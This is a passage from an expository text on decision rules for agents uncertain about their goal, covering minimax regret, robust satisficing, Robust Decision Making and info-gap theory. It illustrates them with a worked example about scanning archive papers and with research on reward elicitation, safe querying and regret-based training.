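No mixture has a maximum regret below 20, because if we give the two readings equal weight, destructive scanning and careful scanning both have an average regret of 20, and leaving the papers alone has 32.5. Equal weights are the least favourable for regret. For any fixed weights, the option with the lowest average regret also has the highest expected value, because the average of the best values is the same whatever the agent does. A minimax regret agent that can randomise therefore acts as if its credence in Contents were 50%, compared with 22% for a maximin agent. Both figures come from the values in the table, not from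 evidence about the goal.

An archivist with nine similar rooms can get the same hedge without randomising, by scanning three rooms destructively and six carefully. Her total regret is 6 × 30 = 180 under Contents and 3 × 40 + 6 × 10 = 180 under Originals, or 20 per room. As with maximin, the hedge works only if the same reading applies to every room. If an opponent could choose the reading separately for each room, her total regret would rise to 300.

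Savage himself had doubts about the rule, and in 1954 he described a case where he expected readers to see that its answer was silly. Someone offers an even bet of five dollars that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and declining it each risk a regret of five dollars, so following the rule means tossing a coin.

Savage found the rule more acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with that of the serious alternatives. If a friend with inside information urges a different option, a person following the rule can reply that her own choice firmly limits what she can lose and the friend's does not. The archive is a middling case by that standard, since the mixture's largest regret is 20, compared with 40 for destructive scanning. He also thought that small regrets arise mostly because people can easily make observations before they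 act, but an agent with two readings of its goal may have nothing to observe. In a new preface in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### Computing minimax regret

For a finite list of readings, minimax regret takes only slightly more work than maximin. The agent first finds the best value it could achieve under each reading, which means solving one ordinary planning problem per reading. The rest is a linear program like the one for maximin. For the archive, with the same probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three options, it is to minimise t subject to

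- t ≥ 100 − (100x₁ + 70x₂ + 35x₃) (Contents)
- t ≥ 40 − (30x₂ + 40x₃) (Originals)
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, with none of them negative

The problem gets much harder if the candidate set is a whole region of reward functions. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that knows only some limits on the reward function, such as an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. These limits might come from an expert, from the user's answers to questions or from the user's past behaviour. Every reward function within the limits is a reading. If V(π, r) is the value of policy π under reward function r, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

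min over π of (max over r and π′ of [V(π′, r) − V(π, r)])

The imaginary opponent now chooses two things, a reward function r and a rival policy π′ that does as well as possible under r. Regan and Boutilier can't list every such pair, so they build up a short list as they go:

1. A policy-finder takes the pairs on the list so far and finds the policy whose largest regret against them is smallest.
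2. The opponent takes that policy and searches the whole region for the reward function that gives it the most regret.
3. If the opponent's figure is no higher than the policy-finder's, the process stops. Otherwise the opponent's pair joins the list and the process repeats.

The policy-finder's figure may be too low because its list is incomplete. The opponent's figure is the true largest regret of the current policy. The minimax regret lies between the two, so a better policy can reduce the largest regret by at most the gap between them.

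In the archive example, suppose the candidate set contains every blend of Contents and Originals, and the list starts with only Contents. The policy-finder chooses destructive scanning, which has a regret of 0. The opponent then adds Originals, under which destructive scanning has a regret of 40. With both on the list, the policy-finder chooses a mixture of one third destructive and two thirds careful scanning, with a regret of 20. No blend gives that mixture a regret above 20 (an equal blend gives it 0), so the process stops.

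The policy-finder's step is an ordinary linear program, but the opponent's step is hard. Under maximin, the opponent only has to make one policy's value low. That value is linear in the rewards, so a linear program finds the worst case. Under minimax regret, the opponent has to maximise the gap between that policy's value and the best policy's value, and which policy is best depends on the rewards. The largest regret always occurs at a corner of the region, where each reward is as high or as low as the limits allow. But separate bounds on 50 rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, more than 10¹⁵, and a corner with higher regret than all its neighbours may still not be the worst. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the whole problem is NP-hard.

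Regan and Boutilier solve the opponent's step with a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record the action that the rival policy takes in each state. This method is exact but practical only for small problems. Letting the variables take fractional values is far faster and gave an average error well below 10% in their tests. But this approximation may miss the worst reward function, so any error underestimates the regret, and the result can't serve as a guarantee.

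### What nondominated policies save

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, improved the opponent's step. A policy is *nondominated* if it is the best policy for at least one reward function in the region. The opponent's rival policy must be nondominated, since by definition it is the best policy for the reward function the opponent chose.

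In the archive example, all three options are nondominated, because each has the highest value for some blend of the two readings. Suppose a fourth option, scanning carefully but storing the papers somewhere damp, were worth 60 under Contents and 20 under Originals. Careful scanning beats it under both readings, so the opponent would never use it as the rival.

If the agent has a list of the nondominated policies, the opponent can go through them one at a time, solving a small linear program for each to find the reward function that most favours that policy over the agent's. The largest difference in value is the maximum regret of the agent's policy. On random problems with up to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the earlier method.

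Most of the computation then goes into listing the nondominated policies. The list's length depends mainly on how many separate numbers define the reward function. In problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 2 nondominated policies when two numbers defined the reward, 10 with four numbers, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. Finding all the policies took about a second with two numbers and 22 hours with eight. The number of states had a much smaller effect.

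A partial list is often good enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, using only the first 500 policies gave a minimax regret within 2% of the correct figure, and with that list the agent could do the calculation in under half a second. If, for every reward function in the region, some policy on the partial list comes within ε of the best possible value, the calculated minimax regret is guaranteed to be at most ε too low. The largest regret of the selected policy is then at most 2ε above the minimum. The 2010 method for building the list gave no way to calculate ε, but a later one did.

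All these methods hold the opponent to one reward function for the whole plan. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that planning becomes much easier if the opponent can choose again at every step, even when the effects of actions are also uncertain. The paper's method is exact if the uncertainty at each step is independent, but otherwise it gives the opponent too much power, as in the nine rooms. The paper also offers a compromise in which the opponent can change its choice only every n steps. A larger n gives a better answer but takes longer to compute.

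Another short cut is to replace regret with a simpler quantity. In *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) tried summing, over all steps, the gap between the reward the agent receives and the highest immediate reward available in that state. In their tests on stock control, policies that minimised this sum had lower regret than policies from a direct approximation of regret. In tests by Rigter and colleagues, however, such policies often had high regret. The sum ignores where an action leads, so its success probably depends on how much early steps affect later ones.

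### Using regret to choose questions

An agent that can consult its user needs to know which questions are worth asking. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper uses questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds on that reward, so either answer halves the interval. An interviewer can also pose the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so the user doesn't have to think in numbers.

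For each state and action, they multiply the width of the reward's interval by how often the agent's current policy, or the opponent's rival policy, takes that action in that state. They then ask about the reward with the highest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects doesn't affect the regret between them, however uncertain it is.

They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A hidden reward function supplied the answers. On average, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions, which means the agent's policy was provably optimal. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove it. At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the total width to 16% of the original,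 but regret fell more slowly.

Questions based on the maximin policy did worse, even when measured by worst-case value, which maximin is designed to maximize. After the first few questions, the minimax regret policies had higher worst-case values than the maximin policies because the regret-based questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

The difference was also large in a test where an agent shares computing resources between two servers. Each question takes a lot of computation because a server has to run simulations to answer it. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based method asked about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68% for the maximin version.

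Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, combined questions to the user about the reward with a partial list of nondominated policies. Each answer rules out some reward functions, and the agent drops any policy that is not best under at least one of those that remain. It finds other policies to add while the user is thinking. They tested the method on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. Twelve numbers define the reward in this model, which has to weigh the intrusiveness of a prompt against delay, and only a caregiver can say how much each matters.

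The initial list was short enough to give a result within a second, and held less than 5% of the nondominated policies. When the agent kept updating it, the upper bound on regret fell to 20% of its starting level after about 12 questions, and the agent found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list, the bound took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and stopped falling at about 18%.

These results assume that the user knows the answers and gives them without error. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work. An archivist may have no settled view of how much a page's text is worth compared with the physical paper. If she answers anyway, the agent will discard readings based on a guess, and the guarantee will cover only the readings that remain.

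A user may find it easier to state what the agent is allowed to change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot knows that it may change some features of the building and must not change others, but it doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, the boxes or some of the doors. It leaves these alone until the user gives permission.

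The robot may ask one question, about at most k features. It first works out which features could matter, which in the example are the carpet, two boxes and one door. It excludes a third box and another door because the best route would never disturb them, whatever the user allowed. The robot then applies minimax regret to the questions. For a given set of things that the user would allow, a question's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking the best question of the same size. The robot asks the question whose largest regret is smallest.

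Zhang and colleagues compared this with a greedy method, which builds a question around the most promising routes. One of their examples adds the possibility that the user will let the robot open a door only if it closes it again. The greedy robot asks whether it may open the door and whether it may leave it open, because its preferred route needs both permissions. The minimax regret robot asks about the door and the carpet. Asking whether it may leave the door open could never gain much, because closing it takes only one extra step.

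In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the greedy method often did as well as the minimax regret method when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets. The minimax regret method had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

This robot uses regret only to choose its question. When it acts, it follows a stricter worst-case rule and never risks changing anything the user might mind. A similar archive agent would not destroy a page until someone had said it could. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already knows one safe policy. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that knows of none and tries to minimise the average number of questions it needs to find one or prove that none exists.

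### How the choice depends on the available options

Regret is a comparison with the best available option, so it can change when a new option becomes available. Suppose the archive gains a conservation laboratory. The agent can now conserve the papers and never scan them, which is worth 10 under Contents, because few people will ever read them, and 100 under Originals. The best value under Originals rises from 40 to 100, and the regrets become:

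| Option | Regret under Contents | Regret under Originals | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Scan carefully | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave the papers alone | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| Conserve and never scan | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The agent now leaves the papers alone. Adding the laboratory option has reversed its choice between the two original options, even though it doesn't choose the laboratory. This can't happen with maximin or the expected value rule, because they score each option independently of the others.

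If the agent can randomise, its best mixture in this example is destructive scanning with probability 9/19 and conservation at the laboratory with probability 10/19, which gives a largest regret of about 47. Careful scanning, which had probability 2/3 before the laboratory was an option, now has none. This mixture includes the new option, but Savage shows that, with other numbers, adding an option can change the best mixture even if the new mixture doesn't include that option.

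Savage credits the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff, and compares using the rule to the behavior of a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. He agrees that this would be absurd if the rule were supposed to find the best option, but replies that he knows of nobody who claims it does. People use the rule when they can't say which option is best.

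He also points out that a rule that never behaves like the butcher's customer has to rank all possible options in a single order. Suppose the rule also satisfies what Savage calls the sure-thing principle, which implies that if two options have the same value under some reading, that reading should not affect the choice between them. Then following the rule practically amounts to having credences. So someone who rejects minimax regret on these grounds, and also refuses to use credences, has to give up the sure-thing principle. Maximin, for example, ranks all options in a single order but violates that principle.

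A more positive defence is that regret is meant to depend on what was possible. Savage remarks that if a banquet committee were about to agree on chicken and then heard that goose was available, it would not be strange for them to compromise on duck. The members who like goose now have a stronger complaint about chicken. If the readings are treated as committee members, the one who cares about the original papers could at first complain only that careful scanning fell 10 points short of the best option, but the shortfall grows to 70 points once the laboratory exists.

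This explains why the regrets change, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the papers alone. Compared with careful scanning, leaving them alone still gains 10 points under Originals and loses 35 under Contents, as before. A committee may have to respond to its members' complaints, but an agent with one user and one ambiguous instruction has no members. The dependence can also be abused, because anyone who draws up the list of options can steer the choice by adding one that the agent won't take.

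Regan and Boutilier's method leaves less room for that, because it compares each policy with every policy possible in the environment. But the set of possible policies still grows whenever the agent gains a new ability. Archivists gained such an ability when copying became cheap, which also gave "preserve" more than one reading. So an agent following this rule may reverse old choices just as its goal becomes ambiguous. Adding a reading to the candidate set can also change the agent's choice, for different reasons.

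### Training on the situations with the highest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret to train agents, but they take the worst case over training situations rather than over readings of the goal. In their mouse example, the true goal is to reach the cheese, and they assume that training rewards this correctly in every maze. The opponent chooses only the maze. Their results are therefore evidence about whether training on high-regret situations can teach an agent a goal that its designers have already settled. They mention the case where the reward itself is uncertain in unusual situations, but leave it to future work.

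They prove two theorems. Suppose that the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a share α of the training mazes, so a mouse that heads for the corner may do badly in them. Suppose also that training stops once the mouse's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the highest possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner, because it fails too rarely to lower its average by more than ε. If the cheese is also elsewhere in a share β of the mazes it meets later, and going to the corner can lower its score by more than C in each of those, then its average across all the later mazes can be more than βC below the best possible.

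By the second theorem, if training brings the mouse's largest regret within ε of the minimum, its average score will be within ε of the best possible for any mix of mazes from the same range. The proof requires that the mouse can see which maze it is in. A perfect mouse would then have no regret in any maze, so the minimum is zero, and a mouse within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze.

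An agent unsure of its goal is in a different position because it can't see which reading is right. In the archive, even the best mixture has a largest regret of 20, so a policy that nearly minimizes the largest regret may not come close to the best result under the correct reading. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a weaker version of the theorem for mice that can't see the whole maze, which allows for the regret that no policy can avoid.

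They tested the idea in three simulated environments:

- The cheese is usually in the top-left corner of the maze, but sometimes it is elsewhere.
- The cheese is usually on a dish, but sometimes they are apart.
- The mouse needs keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, with 3 keys and 10 chests, but sometimes there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

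The standard training method draws mazes at random from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods store mazes in which the mouse's regret seems highest and train on those. The more advanced of these methods, ACCEL, also edits the stored mazes to create similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of unusual mazes from 0.001% to 10% and tested each mouse on unusual ones.

Random training produced mice with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL did well at every share in all three environments when it used the exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze. In the dish environment, 1.5 billion steps of random training were less effective than 200 million steps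 of most regret-based methods.

The exact regret is usually unavailable. The estimate tested instead takes the best score the mouse has had in a maze and subtracts its current average score there. If the mouse has never done well in a maze, this estimate can be close to zero even though the true regret is high. In the key environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. The methods also failed when there were no unusual mazes, unless the edits could create some.

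An appendix repeats the experiment with maximin, with the opponent looking for mazes where the mouse's score is lowest. Some mazes are impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores zero in them, so if the opponent can choose one, every policy has the same worst case and maximin gives the mouse no reason to learn anything. The mouse's regret in such a maze is also zero, since no policy could have done better, so an opponent looking for high regret has no reason to choose it. In the corner environment, impossible mazes made up about 80% of the maximin opponent's store for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary mazes. Mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

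## Robust satisficing: being good enough under as many readings as possible

Maximin and minimax regret both judge an option by its worst result. A robust satisficing agent first sets a *threshold*, the level at which an option counts as good enough, and then prefers the option that reaches it under the widest range of readings. There are several ways to measure this range, and they can lead to different choices.

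### Passing under every reading, or under most

In the strictest version, an option must reach the threshold under every reading in the candidate set. Suppose the archive agent's threshold is 70% of the best value available under each reading, which means 70 under Contents and 28 under Originals. Only careful scanning, which scores 70 and 30, meets both. If the threshold is 75%, the minimums are 75 and 30, and no option meets both.

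The agent could then lower the threshold until an option passes. But if it always uses the strictest threshold that some option can meet under every reading, it is following a worst-case rule. If the threshold is the same score under both readings, the highest that works is 35, and only leaving the papers alone meets it, as under maximin. If the threshold is a maximum shortfall from the best option under each reading, the smallest that works is 30 points, and only careful scanning stays within it, as under minimax regret. So the strict version is a separate rule only if the threshold is set in some other way.

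A looser version is to choose the option that passes under the most readings, or under the readings with the highest total credence. With a 75% threshold, each option passes under one reading, so counting gives a three-way tie. If the agent's credence in Contents is 70%, destructive scanning wins, because it has a 70% chance of being good enough and the other two have 30%. But this doesn't account for how badly an option fails. Careful scanning misses the threshold under Contents by 5 points, while destructive scanning is worth nothing under Originals.

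If each reading has its own threshold, neither version requires the agent to compare a point under Contents with a point under Originals, which is an advantage over maximin and minimax regret.

### Robust Decision Making

Most of the practical experience with robust satisficing comes from Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, around the year 2000. They built it for long-term policy questions where people can list plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe how Robalino and Lempert used it to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two:

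1. They built a simulation in which many different people and firms decide how much energy to use, and their decisions affect the economy and later policy.
2. They set a plausible range for each uncertain number in the model. The possible combinations were far too many to run, so a search algorithm picked out 1,611 to represent them.
3. They identified the five numbers that mattered most to the choice of policy, and varied only those.
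4. They calculated each policy's regret in each scenario and looked for policies with low regret across the whole set.
5. They searched the full range of combinations for counterexamples. These can suggest a new policy or a better set of scenarios, and then the analysis starts again.

They found that the combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies became much cheaper at scale or people could learn about them by adopting them.

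An archive agent could apply the same procedure to readings. It would generate many of them, perhaps by varying how much the bindings, the marginal notes and the order of the boxes matter, and then look for those under which careful scanning does badly. If bindings mattered a lot in all of those, the agent might add an option that leaves bound volumes unscanned. This search for new options is a large part of what RDM offers, and the rules in the earlier sections don't include it.

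Applying RDM to an ambiguous goal is a small extension of the method. In 2003 Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, "using different value measures", so they did want strategies to hold up under different views of what matters. But Mogensen and Thorstad set that part of the definition aside, and the energy study varied only facts about the world. RDM's record is therefore only indirect evidence about how well it would handle an ambiguous goal.

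It is also unclear how far RDM is meant to make the choice. Lempert and colleagues have written that it "does not determine the best strategy" but instead reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Elsewhere Lempert recommends robustness and satisficing as criteria particularly suited to deep uncertainty, which is the claim Mogensen and Thorstad examine.

### Info-gap: how wrong the best guess can be

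Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a single best guess. As Ben-Haim (2010) explains, the agent considers sets of possibilities that spread outwards from the guess, and looks for the largest set in which an option is always good enough. For readings, the robustness of a policy π is

the largest α such that V(π) ≥ c under every reading within distance α of the best guess

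where c is the required value. The agent chooses the policy with the greatest robustness. It doesn't need to know how far from the guess the correct reading might be.

To apply this to the archive, suppose the agent's best guess is Contents. Give Originals a weight w and Contents a weight of 1 − w, so that w runs from 0 (Contents) to 1 (Originals). Each blend is itself a reading, on which the archive survives partly as text and partly as paper.

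| Option | Value at weight w | Good enough up to, if 40 is required | Good enough up to, if 60 is required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 100 − 100w | w = 0.6 | w = 0.4 |
| Scan carefully | 70 − 40w | w = 0.75 | w = 0.25 |
| Leave the papers alone | 35 + 5w | fails at the best guess | fails at the best guess |

An agent that requires a value of at least 40 chooses careful scanning, while one that requires at least 60 chooses destructive scanning. The choice differs because careful scanning starts lower but loses value more slowly. Both options are worth 50 at w = 0.5, so the choice changes when the requirement passes 50. If the agent requires only 35, leaving the papers alone is good enough at every w and is the most robust option.

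Reversals like this are central to Ben-Haim's case for the theory. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) discusses the choice between a familiar technology and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. There is no reason to switch if the familiar technology reliably does what is needed, but the new one is worth the risk if it clearly doesn't. Ben-Haim concludes that no general preference for caution or for improvement can settle such choices, because they depend on what the person needs.

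In the archive example, the more demanding agent therefore picks the option that could end up worth nothing. That choice is reasonable if any score below 60 really is useless, since the 30 points that careful scanning keeps under Originals would then be worthless too, but it is hard to defend if the agent only hoped to reach 60. The paper *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* notes that info-gap ignores how unsatisfactory a result is, though the person deciding may well prefer a near miss to a disaster.

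Another argument for info-gap is that a more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. With a requirement of 40, careful scanning is good enough at every w where destructive scanning is, and at some others too, so it is at least as likely to be good enough whatever the probabilities are. Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which greater robustness always means a greater chance of success, though that chance may still be very small.

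The argument doesn't work if two options pass under different readings. With a requirement of 38, careful scanning passes when w is at most 0.8, and leaving the papers alone passes when w is at least 0.6. Which option is more likely to be good enough therefore depends on the probabilities. Info-gap still selects careful scanning, but only because the agent started from Contents.

### Is info-gap a local form of maximin?

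The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap for years. His *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) argues that it is unsuitable for severe uncertainty because it tests options only around an estimate that is, by assumption, poor. A longer critique on his website, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), describes a decision that is satisfactory for most possible values of an unknown quantity, but whose info-gap robustness can be large, small or zero depending on where the estimate lies.

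The archive has the same feature. If 40 is required, careful scanning is good enough for every w from 0 to 0.75. Its robustness is 0.75 if the agent's best guess is w = 0, but only 0.05 if the best guess is 0.7, because a small step towards Originals takes it below 40. If the best guess is 0.8, careful scanning is already below 40 there, although it is good enough across three quarters of the range.

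Ben-Haim replies that the theory never assumes the estimate is right. It measures how wrong the estimate can be before the choice stops being good enough, and if it can be very wrong, the agent can be confident far from the estimate as well as near it. This seems right, since a robustness of 0.75 on a scale that ends at 1 is not local in any ordinary sense. But the result still depends on the starting estimate, and Ben-Haim accepts that changing the best guess usually changes the decision. This dependence matters a great deal for ambiguous goals, because an agent that can't say whether Contents or Originals is the better guess has no estimate to start from.

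Sniedovich also complains that the theory is not new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* calls the theory's robustness model a simple instance of Wald's maximin. In the archive, we can imagine an opponent that picks the worst blend within distance α of Contents, and an agent that looks for the option that withstands the largest α.

Ben-Haim answers that the two rules can still choose differently. Suppose the agent knows that w is at most 0.7. The worst values are then 30 for destructive scanning, 42 for careful scanning and 35 for leaving the papers alone, so maximin selects careful scanning. But if the agent needs 60, none of these worst cases is acceptable, and info-gap selects destructive scanning because its value stays above 60 up to a higher w. Ben-Haim grants that an economist could describe this choice as maximin by an agent that believes w is at most 0.4, but adds that the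 agent can't adopt that belief just because it would make the worst case acceptable.

I don't think these positions conflict. Sniedovich is right about the mathematical form, and Ben-Haim is right that an agent trying to meet a requirement can choose differently from one that knows a limit on its uncertainty.

*Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes an assessment by Hayes and colleagues, who ask future users to explain why info-gap should give insight in their case, rather than simply claim that it handles severe uncertainty. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends methods such as RDM and info-gap as procedures for building models, finding options and deciding when to stop. On this view, it matters little if the final choice rule is an old one. This defence suits RDM better, since RDM consists mostly of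 a repeated search for new options.

### Does counting readings bring probabilities back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish two forms of robust satisficing. In the first, an agent should choose an option whose outcome is good enough in as many states of the world as possible. In the second, the agent has a set of probability distributions that its evidence doesn't rule out, and it should choose an option whose expected value is good enough on as many of them as possible. They discuss only uncertainty about facts, but both forms also apply to readings of a goal. The first form then counts the readings under which an option is good enough, and the second counts the probability distributions over readings on which the option's expected value is good enough.

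Suppose the archive agent commits only to a credence in Contents between 40% and 80%. If good enough means an average value of at least 45, careful scanning meets that standard at every credence in the range. Destructive scanning meets it only at credences of 45% or more, which is seven eighths of the range, so the agent scans carefully. If good enough means at least 60, destructive scanning meets the standard across half the range and careful scanning across only an eighth, so the agent scans destructively.

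According to Mogensen and Thorstad, robust satisficing is appealing because the choice doesn't rest on any single credence. An agent that picks one best guess and maximises expected value may choose something terrible on other credences its evidence allows. Other rules for sets of probabilities have a similar fault. One permits any option that is best on at least one distribution in the set. Another compares options only by their lowest expected value, so in the archive example both kinds of scanning would be assessed entirely at the 40% credence. A third permits only options that are best on every distribution, and no option in the archive example meets that condition.

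But to say that one option passes on "more" credences than another, the agent needs a way to measure ranges of credences. There are infinitely many credences between 40% and 80%, so the agent can't just count them, and "seven eighths of the range" assumes that stretches of equal length count equally. That assumption looks very much like a probability distribution over credences. If it is one, the agent had a precise credence all along, because averaging over the distribution gives exactly 60%. At 60%, destructive scanning is worth 60 and careful scanning 54, so the expected value rule picks destructive scanning.

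Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply. A probability distribution has to range over possibilities of which exactly one is true. Many philosophers who favour sets of probabilities deny that any one member of the set is correct. They think that when the evidence is vague, the right state of mind is equally vague, and the whole set represents it. In that case, a measure of how much of the set supports an option isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is, and point out that writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one of them is correct.

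They think the charge is harder to escape if the agent counts states of the world, because exactly one state is the true one. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged something close to this in 1972. They measured an early decision's robustness by the share of acceptable long-run plans it leaves open, and noted that using this measure is equivalent to treating all the plans as equally likely and valuing each at 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not.

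Readings fall somewhere between the two. If the person who said "preserve this archive" had one reading in mind, only that reading is correct, and an agent that counts the readings under which an option is good enough is treating them as equally likely. If she had never thought about scanning, there may be no fact about which reading is correct. The count can then measure how much an option satisfies of what she might reasonably want, but it isn't a probability. The agent would still have to justify weighting the readings equally.

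### Why stop at good enough?

An agent could seek robustness without satisficing by looking for the option that is *best* under the widest range of readings or credences. Lempert has described robust satisficing as inspired by a rule of this kind, Starr's domain criterion, which dates from the 1960s. An agent using this criterion gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and chooses the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of them. In the archive example, destructive scanning is best under half of all possible credences, careful scanning under 28% and leaving the papers alone under 22%, so the agent would choose destructive scanning.

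Writers on RDM sometimes appeal to Simon, who thought people settle for a satisfactory option because searching for a better one takes effort. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think this justifies settling for a satisfactory option in the final choice, since by then all the options have been found and comparing them takes little more effort. They look for a justification in the theory of voting instead.

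Suppose each probability distribution is a voter. The domain criterion is then like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter names every candidate they find acceptable. One weakness of ordinary elections is that similar candidates can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version.

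The same thing can happen in the archive. Suppose the agent could also scan destructively but keep the covers, which is worth 99.5 under Contents and 1.5 under Originals. Plain destructive scanning is now best only when the credence in Contents is above 75%, a quarter of the range. Keeping the covers is best across 26% of the range and careful scanning across 27%. The domain criterion therefore switches to careful scanning because a trivial variation was added to an option it previously favoured. Anyone can divide an option into variations like this, so a rule that is sensitive to them depends on how the agent happens to describe its choices.

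This can't happen with a fixed threshold. If good enough means an average of 45, careful scanning passes at 62.5% of credences and destructive scanning at 55%, whatever other options are on the list. But RDM usually defines good enough as low regret, which depends on the best available option. If the threshold is 70% of the best value, for example, adding the conservation laboratory raises it from 28 to 70 under Originals, so careful scanning, which used to pass under both readings, now passes only under Contents. Lempert and colleagues defend regret on the grounds that people want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that avoiding vote-splitting matters much more.

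Another objection to a threshold rule is that an agent could pick a passing option when a better one has no extra drawbacks. They answer that passing as widely as possible can be necessary without being sufficient, so the agent can use another test to choose among the options that pass. The more serious difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that approval voting is only one alternative to ordinary elections. Showing that it beats the domain criterion doesn't show that it beats every voting method that needs no threshold.

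### Where a threshold could come from

In the archive example, info-gap can select any of the three options depending on the required value, so an agent that sets that value itself is nearly free to choose its action. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* criticizes the theory for taking "good enough" as given, although this is the hard part. The more an agent requires, the less error it can tolerate, and somebody has to decide how to trade one against the other.

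Sometimes the requirement comes from outside. Ben-Haim mentions a regulator that limits the chance of failure to one in a million per year, and a firm whose owner would be content with another 40 years in business. An archivist might have a legal duty to produce readable copies on request, which would set a threshold under Contents but not under Originals.

A threshold based on the best available option can always be calculated, but it can mislead. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of runaway global warming that makes the Earth uninhabitable. We would call this a catastrophe even if we learned that nothing could have prevented it, although regret would then be zero. The threshold can also mislead in the opposite direction, because an option can fall far short of the best and still do no harm.

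Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points for an AI agent. The *baseline value* is the value that results if nobody deploys the agent, so anything lower means the agent has made things worse. But a robot that knocks over a vase has also made things worse, so the baseline can't distinguish a catastrophe from a mishap.

The second point supplies a scale. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is the value of a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. If V⁰ is the baseline value and V^⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is η-catastrophic when

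V ≤ η V^⊥ + (1 − η) V⁰

for some η between 0 and 1. When η is 0, this means doing no better than the baseline. When η is 1, it means that the agent has wiped out all the value that separates the present world and its likely future from an arbitrary arrangement of matter. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, which is usually true because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves.

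Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer is considering adding an AI to help. One very simple distribution fills every cell of the world with a random block, and another leaves every cell empty. Neither is at all likely to contain a city, so losing the difference between the baseline and the orthogonal value means losing the city. Neither is likely to contain the designer's worst nightmare either, which in their example is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. They prefer the orthogonal value to the worst possible value because they are concerned with an agent that does damage while pursuing something else, rather than a malicious agent that aims for the worst outcome.

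Suppose the papers in the archive would stay in their boxes without the agent. The baseline is then 35 under Contents and 40 under Originals. A random arrangement of paper fibres and ink would preserve neither the text nor the papers, so the orthogonal value is 0 under both.

| Option | Shortfall from the best, Contents | Shortfall from the best, Originals | Share of baseline lost, Contents | Share of baseline lost, Originals |
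| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 0 | 40 | none | 100% |
| Scan carefully | 30 | 10 | none | 25% |
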